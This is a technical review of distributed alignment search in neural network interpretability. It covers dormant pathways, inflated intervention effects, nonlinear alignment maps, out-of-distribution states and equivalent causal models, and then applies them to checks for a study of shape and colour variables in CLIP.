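Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a subspace that passes its test even if the network processes ordinary inputs differently. Researchers have identified several ways this happens, mostly in language models and in networks small enough to work through by hand.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated the problem with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output:

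```
h      = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x
```

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal.

Suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 5, so the states differ by (2, 0, 2). Replacing the base state's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source state's component adds (1, 1, 0) to the base state.

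| Exchanged part | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Second unit | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Third unit | (3, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal direction | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The diagonal direction gives the right output even though the third unit still holds the base's value. The difference in the first unit sets how far the exchange moves the state, and that movement changes the output through the second unit. The DAS loss depends only on the output, so it doesn't distinguish this direction from the third unit.

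Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. The model read sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone. It had to supply the recipient's name, which occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this record to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part.

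Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on the hidden units of this MLP and another on the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both on new names and sentence templates. They measured how much each exchange reduced the gap between the model's scores for the correct name and the wrong one. A reduction of 100 per cent makes the two scores equal on average, and a larger reduction makes the wrong name score higher.

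| Exchanged part | MLP in layer 8 (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only its connected component | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Only its disconnected component | 0 | 13.9 |
| Whole state | −8 | 123.6 |

For the residual stream, "connected" means that three of the later heads can read the component. In the MLP, the learned direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected component, and exchanging the whole state slightly strengthens the original answer. A matrix maps the MLP's 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected and have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A successful search in the MLP is therefore not evidence that it has learned to represent the position of the names.

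Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, objected in a 2024 reply. They argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable, and that the illusions observed in practice came from how the directions were trained and evaluated. Wu and colleagues would count such effects, if substantiated, as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

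The three-unit network supports the first objection. One can describe its state along three other perpendicular axes:

```
a = (1, 1, 0)/√2      varies with x, affects the output
b = (1, −1, 2)/√6     varies with x, does not affect the output
c = (−1, 1, 1)/√3     always 0, could affect the output
```

Now the diagonal direction, a, carries the signal, and the third unit is a mixture of the disconnected b and the dormant c. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in this example. DAS treats single units like any other direction, so nothing in the method favors one description over the other.

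The objection is much weaker for GPT-2. Changing the axes within the MLP does not change which directions its output weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that the MLP holds two position signals that normally cancel out and that the exchange separates them, because nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would then need such a pair. The result with random weights makes this even less plausible.

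### Objectives that reward a larger effect

Makelov and colleagues regard their residual-stream direction as faithful to the model's computation. It closely matches the direction that the later heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. Yet exchanging this direction alone had an effect of 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for exchanging the whole state that contains it.

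*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how exchanging part of a network's state can have a larger effect than exchanging the whole state. It uses whole-state patching as a reference for learned exchanges, because patching involves no training and transfers exactly what the network computed on the source.

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the change in output per unit of movement in each coordinate. To first order, replacing the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Exchanging a single direction d of length one adds d(d·Δ) to the state, so its effect is

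```
e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)
```

For a full set of perpendicular directions d₁ to dₙ, the added pieces sum to Δ, so their effects sum to the effect of the whole:

```
e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ) = w · [d₁(d₁·Δ) + … + dₙ(dₙ·Δ)] = w·Δ
```

The effect of one part can therefore exceed the whole effect only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. For example, if the state changes by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 2), the whole effect is 1.

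| Angle of the exchanged direction | Movement of the state | Effect | Effect of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (along Δ) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 31.7° (best) | (0.72, 0.45) | 1.62 | −0.62 |
| 63.4° (along w) | (0.20, 0.40) | 1 | 0 |
| 90° | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w, and its effect is

```
½ (w·Δ + |w||Δ|) = ½ (1 + √5) = 1.62
```

The inputs differ only in the first coordinate. The best direction also moves the second coordinate by 0.45, and each unit of that movement counts double in the output. The remaining direction moves the second coordinate back by 0.45, which is why it contributes −0.62. The variable's own direction has an effect of exactly 1, so the best direction's larger effect does not mean that it isolates the variable more cleanly.

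If the gradient is (0, 2) instead, we get a two-dimensional example of a dormant pathway: replacing the whole state has no effect, but replacing only its component along the best direction still has an effect of 1.

DAS tends to select such directions because its cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen language models on 90 tasks. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input. Standard DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model.

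They then changed only the loss, to a squared error that penalises both overshooting and undershooting the whole effect. Starting from the same initial directions, DAS ended a median of 3.0 per cent away from the whole effect, so the loss accounted for nearly all of the excess at this location.

Deeper inside six of the smaller models, standard DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review that contained the word "cherished". Exchanging the whole state at that word in layer 10 had 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire review, while exchanging only the DAS direction had 86 per cent.

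The squared error also worked at these locations when it had the right target. When the target was the whole-state effect at each location, the learned effects rose by about 0.91 for each unit of that effect. But when the target was the effect of replacing the entire input, the median excess was nearly as large as for standard DAS. A search can be expected to approach the target it is trained on, so we can learn little about the network from the size of a learned effect.

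Much of the excess inside the models depends on attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at the values they had for the base input, 58 per cent of the excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its effect. Many learned directions apparently work by making later tokens attend to the edited token more than they normally would.

Whole-state patching could underestimate the variable's effect if the source state also contains another property that pushes the output the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this with sentences in which the verb has to agree with a singular or plural subject. In the original pairs, the subject changed both its number and its noun, as from "minister" to "senators". When they changed only the number, the median effect of DAS was still 1.20 to 2.14 times the effect of patching the whole state, compared with 1.17 to 2.09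 times before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

Comparing a learned subspace with whole-state patching makes most sense for pairs that differ in a single variable. If the base and source differ in both colour and shape, whole-state patching should fail a test of colour alone, so a learned subspace that does better is a good sign. Patching one token can also miss information that the network spreads over many tokens, as with the background strips around coloured squares. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly allowed for this by also patching a second region of the same layer, which changed their counts very little.

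Matching the reference also doesn't prove that a direction is the right one. In the three-unit network, for example, the diagonal direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the excess because it measures only how often the answer is correct, not how much the output moves. At the last state before the output, the median accuracy per model was 96 to 100 per cent for standard DAS and 93 to 97 per cent for whole-state patching. This gap is far smaller than the gap between the two methods' effects.

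### Alignment maps that compute the variable

The rotation that DAS learns is an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the network's state in coordinates meant to match the causal model's variables. Causal abstraction theory does not require this map to be linear, and a flexible enough map can supply a variable that the network lacks.

Suppose a network stores each object as a single number: 1 for a red square, 2 for a blue square, 3 for a red circle and 4 for a blue circle. A lookup table can translate these numbers into a shape and a colour:

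```
base      1  →  (square, red)
source    4  →  (circle, blue)
exchange the colour:  (square, blue)  →  2
```

The network continues with the number 2, as if the red square had turned blue. Every colour swap succeeds this way, even though the network has only an indivisible code for each kind of object and colour exists as a separate variable only in the table.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a very general version of this. For any causal model and any network, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the output that the causal model predicts, if five assumptions hold:

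- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output can result from some state.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the model's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works much like the lookup table. Each input has its own state, so the state determines the input and therefore the value that the causal model's variable should have. The map puts that value in one coordinate and keeps all the other information in the spare one. After an exchange, the reverse map can send the new coordinates to a state from which the network produces the required output. The map has to be tailored to the network and all its inputs, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn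 it from limited data.

Sutter and colleagues also learned such maps in practice. They gave Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters the same kind of task as GPT-2, choosing the name that occurs only once, and used a reversible neural network as the alignment map. With this map, models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent when their weights were still random, even though random models can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's last assumption.

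The same happened with a small network that classifies whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation. Flexible maps scored over 80 per cent before the network was trained. After training, linear DAS did much worse in the third layer than in the first, but flexible maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so they could not show where the linear variables are.

The theorem does not apply to a linear map because the map can't be adjusted separately for each state. The same rotation applies to every input and preserves all distances and angles. The exchange can only add a projection of the difference between the source and the base. If the network stores a single number per object, a linear exchange transfers either the whole number or nothing.

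Having more dimensions does not necessarily help. Suppose each of the four kinds of object has its own perpendicular axis:

```
red square  = (1, 0, 0, 0)      blue square = (0, 1, 0, 0)
red circle  = (0, 0, 1, 0)      blue circle = (0, 0, 0, 1)

source − base:   v = (−1, 0, 0, 1)     red square to blue circle
needed change:   p = (−1, 1, 0, 0)     red square to blue square
```

If p were the projection of v onto some subspace, p·v would equal p·p. But p·v is 1 and p·p is 2, so no exchange within a linear subspace can turn the red square into exactly the blue one. The exchange could do this only if the network gave shape and colour separate directions.

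The Pythia results also suggest that linear maps are more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close to 100 per cent accuracy only late in training, at about the time the model learned the task, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. However, Sutter and colleagues found that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may also have learned part of the task. They call this a dilemma, because a linear search misses variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while an unrestricted search can find variables that do not exist.

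The flexible maps did fail one test: their interchange intervention accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. New sentences with familiar names had not exposed this problem, so it matters which parts of a test set are new. A map that has memorised how to handle "Juana" and "Kristi" can still score well on new sentences about them.

### States outside the normal range

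Even a linear exchange can produce a state that no input would produce. Suppose the states produced by one class of input fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and two of those states are (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, proved that some exchange of coordinates produces a state outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that when Boundless DAS, the version that learns the size of the subspace, was applied to a language model, the exchanged states differed more from natural states than natural states differed from one another. They obtained similar results for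 two other common kinds of intervention.

Leaving the natural range can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then

```
W(h + v) = Wh
```

and the layer's output does not change. Another harmless case is a coordinate of which later layers use only the sign. Exchanging +3 for +1 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the network handles it as before.

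A harmful case occurs in a small network that Grant and colleagues built. It has four inputs and three hidden units, and classifies a state as A if the units' sum is positive and otherwise as B:

```
u1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
```

Each class has two natural states. The average state of class A minus that of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to a B state should turn it into an A.

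| State | Hidden units (u1, u2, u3) | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| B₁ + difference = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| B₂ + difference = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

Both interventions succeed, but the first works only through u3, which is 0 for every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would wrongly conclude that the network normally distinguishes A from B along this direction.

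An unnatural state can also have effects that a test does not reveal. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number representing the context. When this number is low, the network classifies the altered B₁ as A, as intended. At 0.9, it classifies the altered B₁ as C, although it would still classify every natural state as A or B. A test that included only low values would miss this.

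To keep the exchanged states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues added a term to the training loss of DAS. It penalises the distance between each exchanged state and the average of natural states that have the variable values the exchanged state should have. In the language model, a small penalty reduced the difference from natural states without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on this distance alone reduced the difference from 0.032 to 0.007 and improved results on groups of classes that the search had not used.

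The penalty lowers the risk but can't remove it, as Grant and colleagues point out, because a state can be close to natural states and still be processed differently. In their small network, the average of A₁ and A₂ is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three hidden units are 0 for this state, so the network classifies the average A state as B. The length of the edit can't be used to detect an artificial effect either, since exchanging a subspace never moves a state further than replacing it completely.

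Exchanged states also don't all have to be natural. If two properties always occur together in the available inputs, separating them always creates an unfamiliar state, but separating them may be the only way to find out which one the network uses. Grant and colleagues conclude that whether such a state is harmful depends on the claim. It may be acceptable evidence that a direction can control the output, but poor evidence about which hidden units normally control it.

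### Several causal models that fit the same data

An exchange can work through the network's usual computation and still mislead if the researcher assumes the wrong causal model. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) made this problem easy to measure in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They used images of three coloured handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. A network could therefore get the right answer from the digits' shapes or from their hues alone.

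Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues then edited one digit at a time. On the edited images, the networks' answers differed from shape-based answers in 26 per cent of cases. Hue-based answers differ from shape-based answers equally often, so the networks behaved as one would expect if they relied on hue.

More images of the original kind would not have helped. Suppose two causal models agree on all ordinary images but disagree on 26 per cent of edits. The ordinary images can't show which model is right, and any set of predictions for the edits must differ from at least one model on at least 13 per cent of the edits. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general form of this argument for causal models with two-valued variables, with a lower bound that does not shrink as the number of observations grows.

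The procedure compares the candidate models directly. It keeps a list of all candidates that fit the data so far and finds a permitted intervention for which they predict different results. It then performs that intervention on the real network and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. When the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention, it stops and certifies that those predictions all match the network's results. For the digit networks, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

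The same principle applies to DAS. Wu and colleagues tested four programs for judging prices in Alpaca, and two passed. Only pairs of inputs for which those two predict different answers could have decided between them, however many other pairs were tested. If each test has two possible results, telling eight distinct programs apart takes at least three tests in the worst case.

The certificate is valid only if the list of candidate causal models contains the network's true one. In some of the digit networks, information bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and certificates about interventions on that unit could be wrong without warning. Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore checked the certificates with twenty additional random interventions. This check is useful and takes little compute, but it exposed only 69 per cent of the invalid certificates.

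### A search that failed on held-out pairs

A researcher can also fail to find a usable variable despite having a plausible causal model and a network that clearly holds the relevant information. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carried digit in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as it added multi-digit numbers. Linear probes could read the carries from the model's activations about equally well at an early stage of its fine-tuning and in the finished model.

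Dalton then used Boundless DAS to swap the carry between matched problems, much as Mueller and colleagues had done with DAS in other models. Dalton chose the pairs so that a swap should change only one digit, and counted a swap as successful only if the whole answer was correct.

On 64 held-out pairs, exchanging the learned subspaces produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6 per cent) at the early stage and eight pairs (12.5 per cent) in the finished model. The exchanges often changed other digits. Dalton also replaced the complete layer-27 activations of the eight tokens before the relevant column, and this never produced the predicted answer on another 64 pairs.

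These scores are far too low to support a claim that the learned subspaces hold the carry, no matter how well a probe can read the carry. They are weaker evidence that the model lacks the variable, as in the earlier searches for a carry. Besides a non-linear code, Dalton mentions that the model may spread the carry over many places or may not add column by column as the causal model assumes. Dalton also mentions that the search may have looked in the wrong location or failed to find the best subspace.

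## Which of these problems affect the findings on images?

Lepori and colleagues avoided several of these problems through their choice of where and how to search. However, they don't specify whether, in the discrimination task, the object that supplies a new colour has the same shape as the object that receives it. If the shapes match, copying the whole object would work as well as copying the colour alone. The RMTS pairs mostly avoid this ambiguity, so they are better evidence that CLIP separates shape from colour.

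### More parameters than pairs

A rotation of 768 dimensions has

```
768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528
```

free parameters, or about 147 for each of the 2,000 training pairs. This overstates the freedom of the search, because the exchange depends only on which subspace the method selects, and rotating the coordinates within that subspace changes nothing. Selecting k of 768 dimensions takes k(768 − k) numbers.

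| Size of the subspace (k) | Free parameters that matter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 767 |
| 3 | 2,295 |
| 100 | 66,800 |
| 384 | 147,456 |

No size gives more than the last row, which is half the full count. But even three directions have more free parameters than there are pairs, so only the scores on held-out pairs are evidence.

The held-out pairs came from the network's own test images, with new positions and new pixel noise, so a subspace that had only fitted accidents of the training images would fail on them. But the pairs used the same 16 colours and 16 shapes. One colour can change into another in 16 × 15 = 240 ways. If half of the training pairs should turn "different" into "same" and all colour changes are equally likely, each change occurs about four times among those 1,000 pairs, and only about 1.5 per cent of the changes never occur. Nearly every colour change in the test had therefore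 already appeared in training, so the test does not show that the subspace could transfer a seventeenth colour. The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues failed to generalise to new names, although a linear map can memorise much less.

The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* examined how far this freedom can mislead researchers studying BERT, whose states also have 768 entries. It repeated Geiger and colleagues' experiment on sentence pairs, exchanging 256 dimensions at layer 9, and then damaged the network or the labels.

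| Condition | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained network, best of three runs | 0.95 |
| Random weights throughout | 0.39 |
| Random weights in the output layer and last two layers | 0.70 |
| Trained network, predicted answers shuffled | 0.51 |

The low score for the random network is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass, because a search has little chance of changing an output that hardly responds to anything. The network's F1 score on the task was 0.333, the same as giving one answer to every input with two equally common classes.

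No method can predict random answers on new pairs, so the training loss is more informative than the score for shuffled answers. With shuffled answers, the loss stayed almost nine times as high as with the correct ones, so the rotation could not fit arbitrary answers even to the pairs it was trained on. But the search used 24,000 pairs, twelve times as many as Lepori and colleagues had, and fitting noise is easier with fewer pairs.

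In the third row, BERT had random weights in its last layers and could no longer do the task, yet DAS made it give the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time. A middling score in one of the weaker image networks is therefore poor evidence that the network has a variable. Small differences between networks are also unreliable, because the three runs on the intact BERT ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 and Lepori and colleagues report no error bars.

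### What did the source object look like?

For the discrimination task, Lepori and colleagues do not report the source object's shape when they exchange colours, or its colour when they exchange shapes. They label their illustrations only with the property being transferred, such as brown replacing orange or a shape made of two circles replacing a cross. It is therefore unclear from the published description whether the other property matched, though the code that generates the pairs would show this.

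Suppose the base shows an orange cross and a brown cross. If the source object is a brown cross, copying all of it in place of the orange cross produces two brown crosses and the answer "same". If the source object is a brown star, copying all of it puts a brown star beside a brown cross, and the answer stays "different". The table gives the percentage of exchanges that would succeed if the subspace copied the whole object, assuming that half of the pairs should end as "same".

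| Shape of the source object in a colour exchange | Should become "same" | Should become "different" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base object's shape | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random, from 16 shapes | 6 | 100 | 53 |
| Never the base object's shape | 0 | 100 | 50 |

If the first row describes the experiment, a network with only an indivisible code for each kind of object would pass. A high score would then show that the network compares the objects using these tokens, but not that it represents shape and colour separately.

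The later experiment, with only 32 kinds of object, weakly suggests that the source object's shape could vary. Its two base objects have the same shape, and each has one of the two colours permitted for that shape. If the source object always had that shape and the second object's colour, it would be the same kind of object as the second base object, and so familiar from fine-tuning. But Lepori and colleagues mention that some source images contained unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour. This evidence is weak because the unfamiliar object may have been the other one in the source image, or may have appeared only in pairs that should turn "same" into "different".

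Neither the wrong-object control nor the test with new vectors can show whether the subspace holds whole objects, since both would give the same results if it did. The sparsity penalty offers some protection. When the source and base shapes match, their shape coordinates hardly differ, so the search can leave these coordinates out with little effect on the result, and the penalty favors leaving them out. This doesn't work if the network uses an indivisible code, because such a code has no separate shape coordinates.

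The design for RMTS is clearer. The source object comes from the other pair, and only the property to be transferred is edited, so its other property keeps its original value. If the objects in the two pairs are independent, their shapes match only one time in sixteen, and copying the whole object would again score about 53 per cent. The exchanges of shape and colour succeeded in CLIP's early layers on this task too, which is good evidence that the network fine-tuned on RMTS has separate variables for them. This also makes separate variables more likely in the network fine-tuned on discrimination, because it started from the same pretrained weights.

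### Copying the answer in RMTS

An exchange with no effect would score 0 on RMTS, so the scores near 50 per cent in CLIP's deep layers need another explanation. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the exchange copies the source image's overall answer, which is right when the edited object belonged to a matching pair and wrong otherwise.

Copying a whole object also gives an average close to 50 per cent, but it fails on different images. Sorting the exchanges into four equally common groups would distinguish these explanations. The table applies when the source object also differs from the receiving object in the other property.

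| Receiving pair should become | Source object's pair before the edit | Colour alone | Whole object | Source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| different | same | right | right | right |
| different | different | right | right | wrong |
| same | same | right | wrong | right |
| same | different | right | wrong | wrong |

The last row is the only one where transferring colour alone succeeds and both alternatives fail. A score for that row would be much more informative than the overall average, and researchers could compute it from the existing exchanges without training anything new.

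The shortcut is not a serious problem for the early-layer results. Attention within each pair peaks at layer 5, and attention between the two pairs peaks later, so an object's tokens at layer 2 or 3 are unlikely to contain the answer for the whole image.

### Effects that the method itself may produce

Lepori and colleagues searched the residual stream because of the earlier criticism of DAS. This was sensible because the residual stream has no large built-in set of disconnected directions like the one behind the dormant pathway in GPT-2's MLP.

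But effects can be inflated in the residual stream too. Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects there using DAS with a cross-entropy loss like the one in the image study.

The same-different task itself gives some protection against overshooting. Suppose the first object has the value 1 along a colour direction and the second has 3. Moving the first object to 3 makes them match, but moving it to 5 leaves them as different as before, whereas in a language task, pushing further in the right direction usually just makes the desired word more probable. This protection applies only to exchanges that work through the comparison. A direction that acted directly on the answer could overshoot and still produce the desired answer, although the wrong-object control makes a general push towards "same" unlikely.

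Unnatural states are also easier to check for here than in most studies. Every colour occurs with every shape, so each successful exchange should produce the state of an object that can be drawn. If a colour exchange turns an orange cross brown, a researcher can draw the base image with a brown cross, run the network on it and compare the tokens with the exchanged ones. Comparing two drawings of the same brown cross with different pixel noise would show how much difference to expect. Lepori and colleagues report no such comparisons.

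Failures in deep layers are sometimes good evidence that a search is not too flexible. The search at layer 8 used the same number of dimensions and pairs and the same loss as the search at layer 2, but it did not find a usable variable. This evidence is only partial here, because the deep object tokens may no longer affect the answer, in which case no search could succeed, however flexible.

The lower scores of the networks with other pretraining are better evidence. Their object tokens must affect the answer in early layers, since the information has to leave those tokens. Yet the same flexible search still scored lower in them than in CLIP. Part of the gap may come from the networks' own errors, especially in the one that started from random weights. That network also can't stand in for an untrained one, because it was trained on the task.

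### Objects that fit the patches

In these images, every token belongs either to one object or to the blank background. In a photograph, a patch at the edge of a cup also contains part of the table, and the cup may cover 30 patches that all look different. Lepori and colleagues describe aligning objects with patches as a simplification that let them use existing tools. Because of this alignment, researchers don't have to decide which tokens to exchange, and the network has much less work to do to separate an object from its surroundings.

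Tests that use only white backgrounds also cannot show whether a network relies on the background. A student project at Stanford, *interchange interventions on vision models*, applied DAS to a ResNet to compare its dependence on object colour, object shape and background colour. Background colour mattered most in the preliminary results. In the rendered scenes, which have detailed backgrounds, Lepori and colleagues found that objects in CLIP and DINOv2 attended more to the background even in the early layers, so the stage in which objects attend mainly to themselves was less distinct.

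The alignment also introduced a difference between the networks. DINOv2 has patches of 14 pixels, so its objects were about 21 pixels wide instead of 28. Its position vectors were made for images of 518 by 518 pixels and had to be interpolated for smaller images. Lepori and colleagues suspect that this interpolation caused a spike in attention in its first layer. Comparisons between DINOv2 and CLIP therefore involve these differences as well as pretraining, though DINOv2's success is no less impressive.

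### The missing checks

Whole-object copying is the most urgent check and the easiest to run. It uses the existing pairs and replaces the complete states of an object's tokens with those of the source object at every layer. If this scores about 50 per cent on the discrimination pairs while the learned subspaces score near 100, the source objects must usually have differed in the other property, and the case for separate variables is strong. If whole-object copying also scores near 100, those pairs cannot test separation, and new ones are needed. The same run would provide the untrained reference that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend for judging the size of a learned effect.

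A further test could use both learned subspaces at once. It would give a red square the colour of a blue star and the shape of a green circle, and place it beside a blue circle. The answer should be "same". If each subspace carried a whole object, the two exchanges would conflict.

Language-model researchers already test both properties explicitly. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used the RAVEL benchmark to test whether an intervention can change which country a model places a city in without changing the continent, and the reverse. DAS did far better on this than the sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split a state into many rarely active features) or single neurons. For images, researchers could attach output layers that name an object's colour and shape, then check that each exchange changes one answer but not the other.

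Running the search on an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from the architecture and the search itself. The network's output layer should still be trained on the task so that its answers depend on the image, unlike those of the random BERT. This comparison would be most useful for colour. A patch token starts as a linear function of the pixels, so a linear exchange can transfer a patch's average colour even when the weights are random.

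Researchers could also check whether fine-tuning created the variables by freezing the original CLIP, training only an output layer to judge "same" or "different", and running the same searches. Tartaglini and colleagues' linear probes worked on the frozen CLIP, which suggests that this is feasible. A variable found this way would have existed before fine-tuning. A low score would not show that the variable was absent, because the frozen network might contain it without using it for this judgement.

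The search could use 12 of the colours and 12 of the shapes, with the other four of each held out for testing. Success on the held-out properties would be convincing, but failure would be harder to interpret, because 12 colours differ from one another along at most 11 directions, and a new colour may differ from them along another.

A harder version would use colours and shapes that were also absent from fine-tuning. CLIP with 32-pixel patches, fine-tuned on all 256 kinds, was still correct on entirely new shapes and colours 95.8 per cent of the time in the discrimination task and 90.5 per cent in RMTS. Its answers would be reliable enough to score an exchange.

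The rendered scenes are a good first step towards natural images. CLIP already gets most of them right, and a researcher can render the same scene again with one object in a different colour. The resulting pairs are closely matched and have textured backgrounds and objects that cross patch boundaries. Lepori and colleagues analysed attention on these scenes but reported no exchanges.

Photographs would be an even harder test, because the colour and shape of real objects are often correlated. Bananas, for example, are usually yellow, whereas the artificial images pair all 16 shapes with all 16 colours. A network that has learned to separate colour from shape on the artificial images may not separate them in photographs.
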